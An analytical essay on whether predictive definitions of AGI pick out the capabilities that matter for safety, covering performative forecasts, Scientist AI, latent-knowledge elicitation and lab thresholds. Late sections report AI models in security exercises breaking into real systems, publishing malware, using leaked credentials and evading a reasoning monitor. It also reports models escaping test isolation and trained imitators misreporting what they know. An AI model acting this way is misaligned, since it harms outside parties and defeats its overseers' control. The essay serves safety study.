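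AI agents can make the same mistake. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) explains that hidden factors may influence both an agent's choice of action and the outcome, so a model that predicts its observations accurately can still get the effects of interventions wrong. *Outcome-Aware Agents* offers a simple correction for some cases. The planner predicts the next state with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. In the study's simulated worlds, this handles actions exactly right, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about how the world works.

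Both definitions should therefore say whether they cover probabilities of the "do" kind. If they don't, a system could satisfy them and still be useless for planning. If they do, the knowledge they describe helps a system act, and acting well can require that knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent able to keep solving a decision task as its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of them, whatever its design or training. That model can then be used to plan for any other goal. The result doesn't hold for every kind of competence, since *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how likely each action is to lead to each state.

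### Some knowledge takes experiments

If nobody had recorded how ill the patients were, nobody could work out the drug's effect from the hospital's records, however long they thought about it. The hospital would have to run a randomised trial. Sceptics of superhuman AI argue more generally that time and materials limit progress more than intelligence does. A program can learn to detect cancer from old scans because doctors later find out who had the disease. Learning to cure cancer is harder, they argue, because a patient who dies after one treatment can't try another. Simulations could replace some trials, but the sceptics think accurate simulations of anything as complex as a body are far too expensive.

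Correct probabilities may not be enough to act on. Suppose exactly one of ten drugs works, and the evidence so far doesn't favour any of them. The correct probability for each is 10%. A system that gives these figures predicts as well as its evidence allows, but anyone who uses them to choose a drug still has a 90% chance of choosing a useless one.

It is less convincing as an argument that better predictors would make little difference. A system with an accurate model of the chemistry might identify five of the ten drugs as depending on the same reaction, and predict that a cheap laboratory test would show whether that reaction occurs in patients. That test would cut the list to five. If the candidates have to be tested one after another, the average number of trials would fall from about five to about three. Better prediction can therefore reduce the number of experiments people need, though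 the remaining ones would still take time and money.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, and use the results to choose the next experiments. ARIA calls this the "early shoots" of the technology. These systems act as well as predict, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a very good predictor of the physical world would also need to steer.

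### Good at the task, bad at the odds

AI agents can also be skilled at a task without estimating probabilities well. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a reviewing agent estimated the chance that the code was correct.

| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
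| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Someone who always predicted a 73% chance of success on tasks with a 35% success rate would have a Brier score of 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. In a standard review, the agents gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. A prompt that made the review adversarial lowered that share to 45%.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same tendency when models estimated their chances of success before starting a task. On one set of computer tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 13 percentage points for the best model to 38 for the worst, and on a harder set it ranged from 15 to 41. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, can make their calibration worse. The useful work these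 systems do would count toward AGI under an economic definition, but they predict their own success at it poorly.

Better training can fix part of this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its eventual results on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and it completed as many tasks as before. But it mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, not which of several attempts at the same task will go wrong.

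### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system may affect the world even if nobody connects it to a planner, because people react to its forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such forecasts performative and gives the example of share price predictions that influence traders and so move the prices.

Suppose a predictor publicly announces the probability of a bank run. If the announced figure is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. Otherwise, the chance is 90%. The only accurate announcements are therefore 5% and 90%. Even complete knowledge of banks and depositors wouldn't tell the predictor which of the two to announce, and that choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

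In other cases no announcement is accurate, as with Anna, who walks whenever the system gives at least a 50% chance that she will take the bus. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more serious example. A government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing is certain to prevent the wave, which is otherwise certain to come. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast allows it.

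*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that economists showed in 1954 that an accurate announcement must exist whenever the real probability changes continuously with the announced one. If the system announces 0%, the real probability can't be lower, and if it announces 100%, the real probability can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some announcement from 0% to 100%. This result doesn't apply to Anna and the government because they change their behaviour abruptly at 50%.

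Boeken and colleagues solve the Covid problem by forecasting each case separately, giving a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and 0% with it. Both forecasts stay correct however the government reacts, if the forecast affects the wave only through the decision about distancing. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures for several levels of future emissions instead of guessing which level governments will choose.

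### Why proper scores stop working

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when the forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists.

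Suppose the chance of a run on a second bank is 18% plus 0.4 times the probability the system announces. The only accurate announcement is 30%, because 18% + 0.4 × 30% = 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the system announces 0% instead, the real chance falls to 18% and the expected score improves to 0.18, since lower scores are better. A system that tries to get the best score will therefore announce a 0% chance of a run when the real chance is 18%.

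Even if a system gives only accurate forecasts, it can score better by bringing about one outcome rather than another. For the first bank, announcing 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and announcing 90% has a worse score of 0.09, so the system scores better by making a run unlikely. If the two chances were 15% and 95% instead, the expected scores would be 0.1275 and 0.0475, and the system would score better by causing the run. The Brier score is better for whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of the effect on depositors.

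Oesterheld and colleagues found that better scoring rules help only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some rules can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited. But these rules must penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

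Conditional forecasts don't fully solve the scoring problem either. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of stopping an epidemic and policy B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the government chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 5% chance, the government chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.09. Because the government never tries A, nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false. Boeken and colleagues show that one remedy is to tie the forecaster's reward to how well the decision turns out. But that gives the forecaster an interest in the outcome, which seems at odds with the aim of building a system that only predicts.

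Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more promising way to train the system, which treats the outcome of the last forecast as fixed while adjusting the next forecast to match it. For the second bank, a forecast of 0% leads to an 18% chance of a run, so the system moves to 18%. That raises the real chance to 25.2%, so the system moves there, then to 28.1%, and gradually approaches 30%. For the first bank, a system that starts below 30% ends at 5%, and one that starts higher ends at 90%. The final forecast is accurate in both cases. Which forecast the system ends at still matters a great deal to the bank, but it depends on the starting point and not on what would improve the system's score.

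Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities instead of a single one, using a rule fixed in advance. One version of the rule includes every probability that would be accurate if announced, so the answer for the first bank would contain both 5% and 90%. Depositors would learn less from this than from a single number, but they would learn that the outcome depends on how they react. Heitzig rejects the alternative of asking how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast, because someone does read it and the answer would not describe the actual situation.

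### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build very capable predictors because they might be safer than agents. Early proposals for such "oracles" mostly involved confining a finished superintelligence and letting it only answer questions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, instead wants to train a system that never acquires goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, calls this system Scientist AI. On their account, an agent needs intelligence, goals, and means of acting on the world, and Scientist AI would have only intelligence.

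Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* By September 2026 it had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of the design, which has three stages.

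1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate question for the system to estimate, and the answer should be close to 0% because the claim conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given a fixed dataset and a starting preference for simpler causal explanations. A second component proposes hidden facts that might explain the data, and the predictor estimates how likely they are.
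3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether the answer itself would cause harm. If the risk is too high, the system gives no answer.

This is close to the repaired version of the absolute definition, which requires the probability supported by a stated set of information. Bengio and colleagues don't promise correct probabilities in any stronger sense, because there may be too little data or the starting assumptions may be wrong.

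The main safety rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor may forecast that announcing a figure of 90% would cause a bank run, but nothing in training makes it more likely to give that answer because of the run. The rule also bars developers from choosing between two versions of the system by checking which one forecast better after release, because that could favour a version that made its forecasts come true. Companies normally compare products this way, so following the rule would take some discipline.

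Where several announcements would be accurate, separate code, rather than the predictor, chooses between them using written criteria. For the first bank, the code might choose 5% because a run would do more harm. The system as a whole still steers the world, but people can inspect the criteria it uses. Heitzig's sets would make such criteria unnecessary.

### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor is very unlikely to emerge by accident. To help a harmful plan succeed, it would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in answers that fit together. They prove that

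chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with the same training error, before any training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and training made dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is reassuring only if *R* and *C* are both small, and nobody has measured either. *R* is tiny if a predictor must make dozens of unrelated errors to be dangerous, but a single flaw in how it understands one kind of harm could produce dozens of related errors at once. *C* should be small if training gives no information about the effects of the system's answers, but this too is an argument about what training is likely to do, not a proof. The software for the first stage is also unfinished, and the paper specifies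 only what it must achieve.

One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might try to make the world more predictable, or gather resources to predict better. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would gain nothing by doing so, because its score depends on a dataset that is already complete. This is a good answer for a single round of training. Later data will include the effects of earlier forecasts, and the design allows developers to use that data in the next round, but even then nobody would select a predictor for having caused those effects.

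*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't fully address what happens if it succeeds, and predicts the same alignment failures as with agents. This concern is serious because, as the search with 20 questions shows, anyone who can ask a superhuman predictor enough questions can extract a plan that a short program can carry out. The guardrail might block questions that mention a harmful goal, but users can disguise their goals, and the predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions.

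Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. Their argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that LawZero is working on such agents. So even if Scientist AI works as planned, it will separate knowledge from goals only inside the predictor, and people will still be able to build agents that use that knowledge to pursue goals.

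### What a system knows and what it reports

All these uses of a predictor assume that it reports what it knows. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of ensuring this "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which match what the system believes but may be wrong if its information is bad.

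Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and engineers grade its answers. On simple code, the system can get full marks by reporting either what it believes or what the engineers will conclude. If it later finds a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice, it will call the code faulty if it reports its own belief, but correct if it reports what the engineers will conclude.

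If the engineers make predictable mistakes, training favours the imitator. Suppose they wrongly approve 5% of the code samples because they always miss the same kind of bug. A system that reports those bugs loses marks on 5% of its answers, while the imitator loses none. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, even with perfect grading during training, no method that looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest system if the graders would make mistakes on some later cases. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

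Real models sometimes have knowledge that they don't report. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally gave correct ones, which showed that they had the knowledge. Showing them a few examples of truthful answers, or training them further on honest answers about other subjects, made their answers truthful more often. The researchers could measure this because they already knew what had happened at Tiananmen, but they would have nothing to check the answers against if a system knew more than anyone else.

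*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past this limit. During training, developers tell the model how well informed each grader is, and afterwards they ask it to answer as if for an ideal grader. They hope the model will draw on knowledge that none of the real graders had. But it might instead learn to imitate an imagined, slightly better engineer, and developers couldn't tell the difference from its answers on easy cases.

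Scientist AI approaches the problem by expressing the hidden facts behind a forecast as ordinary sentences, each with its own probability. Training penalizes probabilities that contradict each other, so a false explanation would have to fit with everything else the system reports. Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to Scientist AI too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", because a system may hold beliefs that it can't put into words. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward.

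Forecasting tests avoid part of this problem, because the grade depends on what happens rather than on what a human grader believes. A system that repeated the experts' expectations about elections would lose points whenever the experts were wrong. But some questions never get a known answer, such as whether a program contains a flaw that no reviewer can find, or whether another AI system intends to deceive its users. On such questions, a system could still tell people only what they would have concluded themselves, even if it beat the experts in every field that evaluators can check.

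## Which capabilities safety work should target

If AGI means a system that predicts better than the experts, it is tempting to make that system the target of safety work. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work should prepare for the capability that creates the danger.
2. A definition of AGI names that capability.
3. So safety work should prepare for AGI as the definition describes it.

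The conclusion follows from the premises, and it makes sense to prepare for whatever creates the danger, but a capability is rarely the only cause. A model that can break into computers is more dangerous if it has an internet connection, and more dangerous still if it tends to ignore limits.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that a definition of AGI identifies the dangerous capability. Most definitions are meant to specify what counts as general intelligence, and they can do that well without mentioning harm. The defining capability would be a suitable safety target only if it were both necessary and sufficient for the danger. If it isn't necessary, harm can arrive before AGI does, while people are still getting ready. People may also spend years preparing for a system that turns out to be harmless if the capability isn't sufficient.

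A model that predicts better than experts in every field except shipping insurance fails the comparative definition, but it is hardly safer than one that does so in every field. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for risk.

### Preparing for a system that out-predicts everyone

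No machine can meet the absolute definition, so safety work needs an achievable target in its place. The closest is a system that predicts everything better than people do and is epistemically efficient relative to all of them, meaning that nobody can tell in advance whether its estimates are too high or too low.

The case for aiming this high is that a safety method that depends on people knowing more than the system will stop working at some point, perhaps without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's reviewers read a model's plans and reject the harmful ones. They catch 90% of the harmful plans from today's model, 50% from its successor and 5% from the model after that. If each model produces 20 harmful plans a year, the number that get through rises from 2 to 10 to 19. The reviewers may not realise they are doing worse, because the plans they miss look fine to them.

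A method that works at any level of capability wouldn't have this problem. The rule in Scientist AI that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers is an attempt at such a method, since it doesn't require anyone to outwit the predictor. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that developers may need to have solved a safety problem by the time a system first gains the property that causes it.

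Isolating a system is an example of a method that capability can defeat. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

The main objection is that nobody can now test a safety method on the system it is meant for. A method that works on the models of 2026 may work only because they are too weak to defeat it. Mathematical arguments can't fully make up for the missing test, because they depend on assumptions about future systems. The safety argument for Scientist AI, for example, depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

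Partial tests are possible because efficiency is relative to someone. In a comment on Arbital's page about efficiency, one reader proposes starting with systems that are efficient relative to an average college graduate. Researchers could ask graduates to supervise a model on questions that specialists can answer, then see whether a new method helps the graduates catch errors they would otherwise miss. Success would show that the method works across that gap in knowledge, but not across a much larger one. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that a method is safe at every level, but less of a reason to stop looking for such methods.

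The same reader argues that assuming a system is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem easier, perhaps because such a system wouldn't cause harm through ignorance. A system with uneven abilities might be skilled enough to do damage and still badly misjudge what it is doing. Safety work that prepares only for a perfect predictor would miss this case.

### Checking an efficient system's plans

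People who check a system's plans need to know about a second property, instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

Arbital illustrates this with chess. If a modern program makes a move that looks foolish to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, because the program won't make a mistake that this player could recognise. Strong players can't always assume this, because even programs far better than any human sometimes make real mistakes. Outside narrow areas like chess, no known system is instrumentally efficient relative to people in general.

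Suppose a hospital asks such a system to shorten its waiting lists, and the plan includes buying a warehouse. A manager might assume that an ordinary planner had made a mistake, but if the planner is efficient, either the warehouse will help in a way the manager can't see or the plan serves a different goal. The manager can't tell which from the plan alone, because an efficient system is good at pursuing its own goals, whatever they are.

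Reviewers could still refuse any step whose purpose they don't understand. That would block the warehouse, but also good ideas that nobody at the hospital can follow. Reviewers could ask the system to explain the step, but they would then need to know whether the explanation is honest, which is the problem of latent knowledge.

Epistemic efficiency alone doesn't produce plans. The price of a heavily traded share is hard to improve on, but as Arbital points out, nobody has found a way to pay a market $100 million to design a nuclear power plant. A market estimates what things are worth but doesn't choose among strategies. A system that meets the absolute definition could likewise produce estimates but no plans until someone connects it to a planner.

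### Thresholds for each field

The comparative definition suggests instead setting a threshold in each field where expert knowledge could do serious harm. AI companies already set thresholds by field, although they don't use this definition and their thresholds mostly concern what a model enables people to do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach either level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

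Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and one for automated research. Mythos 5.1 is a version of Anthropic's strongest model at the time, with fewer restrictions for approved users.

| Threshold | Standard of comparison | What a model must be able to do |
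|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Existing routes to severe harm | Amplify them |
| OpenAI: Critical | Existing routes to severe harm | Open unprecedented new ones |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Significantly help them obtain and use weapons of known types |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | World-leading specialists | Stand in for the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons |
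| Anthropic: automated research | Large, top-tier research teams | Fully automate or dramatically speed up their work |

CB-2 and the research threshold come closest to the comparative definition, because they compare a model with top experts. CB-1 concerns how much a model helps a novice. Suppose an expert completes a dangerous procedure 60% of the time, a novice with ordinary internet access 5%, and the same novice with a model's help 20%. The model has made the novice four times as likely to succeed, which may be enough to cross CB-1. Someone waiting for AI to beat experts would miss this danger, because the novice with the model's help still succeeds far less often than the expert.

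For AI research, Anthropic mainly asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress and whether a model is close to replacing its research staff. An earlier version of the policy could also be read as requiring AI only to double researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The two measures can differ a lot. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that doubles their coding speed makes the whole project only a third faster.

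The company judged that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, and later judged the same of its successor, Mythos 5.2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees about the successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cites a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the factor is above or below 2. A threshold helps a company commit to a decision in advance, but preparations should start before the factor reaches 2, because the danger doesn't suddenly increase at that point.

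Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons to track the danger it had in mind more closely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and so leaves out other ways it might help build a weapon. The comparative definition has the same gap, because a model might make a weapon easier to develop by cheaply testing thousands of mediocre ideas, without beating the best specialist at judging any one of them.

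### Anthropic's judgments on biology

Anthropic decided several times in 2026 that a new Mythos model fell short of CB-2. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could give significant help to well-funded groups trying to build weapons.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 shows why comparisons with experts are hard to interpret. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions that include images, more than double the experts' average of 0.221. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model has surpassed the experts.

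But when experts worked with the model on realistic scenarios, none rated its usefulness at 4, the top of the scale, which means it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

Anthropic also ran an exercise on a harmless counterpart of the problem, protecting crops from an engineered disease. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to develop a strategy. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Here the model largely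 made up for missing expertise, although the specialists still noticed technical problems that it missed.

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 for four reasons: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Poor calibration is the kind of failure that predictive definitions measure. The model produced optimistic plans, overstated what a design could achieve, and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised its plans when challenged, but users without the expertise to challenge it carried the errors forward. Better probabilities would therefore remove part of what keeps the model below CB-2. They wouldn't supply original ideas, so a model could give well-calibrated forecasts about other people's designs and still fall short of the threshold.

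Anthropic again reported poor calibration in Mythos 5.2, released in November, this time about how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered. No team working with the model submitted a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Small improvements from one model to the next make it easy to repeat the previous decision, even if someone is about to find a way around the remaining weaknesses.

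### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

A test of knowledge can't show whether a model helps someone with no laboratory experience do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

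The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

The trial doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

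Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

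By the time of the trial, leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but that knowledge didn't transfer easily to novices. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't always tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

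Specialists and superforecasters had also predicted the trial's results, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figure for the AI group was less than a fifth of their prediction. A model could have forecast the trial better than these experts just by predicting that nearly everyone would fail, whether or not it could help anyone make a virus.

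The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's lesson about thresholds still applies. If the fear is that novices will gain dangerous skills, evaluators have to base the threshold on what novices can do with a model's help, because the model's exam results and forecasts can't substitute for measuring that.

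### Plans and goals as well as knowledge

Both predictive definitions leave out whether a system acts on what it knows. Carlsmith thinks the most serious danger comes from systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capabilities:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning:* it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
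- *Strategic awareness:* its model of the world is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith argues that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a planner that understands this has a reason to seek them and to stop people from taking them away. A system that seeks power might change tactics when people try to stop it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't react to the cleanup.

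This standard differs from both definitions of AGI because of the word "some" in its first property. A planner that is very good at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it forecasts the weather badly and knows nothing about medicine. A perfect predictor that only answers questions might understand power better than anyone but never act on that understanding. Carlsmith also distinguishes writing a plan from pursuing one. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner in this sense unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

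The predictive definitions do leave out agency, but the view that agency matters more than knowledge is easy to overstate. Strategic awareness is a kind of knowledge, and a planner with a poor model of the world will often fail. According to Arbital, a system that models how likely an outcome is after each action, and picks an action that makes the outcome likely, already has enough to start using power as a means to its ends. Since a short program can pick the action, a very good predictor is a large part of a dangerous agent, and safety work has reason to track predictive ability.

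Carlsmith admits that the three properties are imprecise and that some systems that have them are too weak to threaten anyone. It can also be hard to tell whether a system really plans, because its outputs may not show how it produced them.

Some people who forecast AI progress want to stop using AGI as a target. They would rather ask when AI will gain particular capabilities, in what order, and how far apart. They argue that a system able to do every job better and more cheaply than people will probably arrive after the systems that matter most for safety. One well-known forecast instead estimates when a model could predict, with almost no error, what a human expert would write. That threshold is close to a predictive definition of AGI, but concluding that such a model would take power requires many further assumptions.

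Even a specific target is useful only if its wording describes the ability people are worried about. One forecasting question, meant to give warning of AI that improves itself, was when an AI could build a programming system that writes speech-recognition software from scratch. Critics pointed out that existing coding models could arguably do this already with public data and a standard script of fewer than 100 lines, without being able to design anything better than themselves.

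### Harm without superior knowledge

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 provide a test of these targets. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

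In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. To register an account, it searched for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. It eventually published the program, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software. One of the computers leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

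Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, though the evidence suggested otherwise. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system, but failed to do so in the middle of a task.

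Researchers replayed the incident and asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and the model gave 5%. When they asked why it was continuing in that case, the estimate fell to 1–2% or less. Since the target was real, a forecast of 2% has a Brier score of 0.96, where the worst possible score is 1. This behaviour would not qualify as that of an AGI under either the absolute or the comparative definition.

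Better knowledge might not have prevented the harm. In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before. It gave up this route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the program in 22% of replays.

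A 5% chance that the company was real would have been enough for a cautious agent to stop, if harming a real company is more than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. Anthropic calls the failure to stop "recklessness". It calls the slanted reading of the evidence "biased reasoning", and only this second fault is a problem with the model's probabilities.

An incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 shows the difference between the two problems even more clearly. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked without checking whether it had permission. The company shared a name with the fictional target, and the model assumed the exercise included it. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

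A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. Accurate knowledge may have prevented harm in that run, but the model kept attacking in most replays.

These results call for some caution because the researchers altered the transcripts artificially, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour. Anthropic's first account, in July, accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, but the September assessment withdrew that conclusion. Whatever the models believed, they did real harm without knowing more about their situation than people did.

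The incidents don't fully match Carlsmith's account either. Mythos 5 planned over many steps and looked for money and login details, but only to finish its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between models. The danger came from a skilled agent that had unintended access and gave too little weight to who might get hurt.

Anthropic's framework already covers part of this danger. One of its threat models concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal their actions. A system can meet this description without outperforming experts at anything. In August, after the incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although no model had crossed CB-2 or the threshold for automated research.

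The company has also started to test for the behaviour directly. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In tests, monitors that block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed it, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

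### The danger behind each definition

A system can cause serious harm long before it meets either predictive definition of AGI, and meeting one doesn't by itself make a system act, so neither definition identifies the dangerous capability. Developers therefore need to track skills, planning and access separately. Prediction is still worth tracking too, especially an agent's estimates of whether its targets are real and whether it has permission to act. Evaluators can grade those estimates with a proper scoring rule, as they would a weather forecast.

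The table also includes *t*-AGI, Ngo's standard of beating most experts who have time *t* for each task.

| Definition or standard | Capability it picks out | Danger it catches | Danger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute definition | Correct probabilities for every event | People can no longer find errors in a system's forecasts | Harm from any weaker system, and bad goals |
| Comparative definition | Better probabilities than experts in every field | People with harmful aims gain better judgment than any specialist's | Harm from a system that excels in only a few fields, and reckless agents |
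| *t*-AGI | Better work than most experts on most tasks that take time *t* | AI carries out long projects, such as AI research, without people | One dangerous skill in a system that fails at most other tasks |
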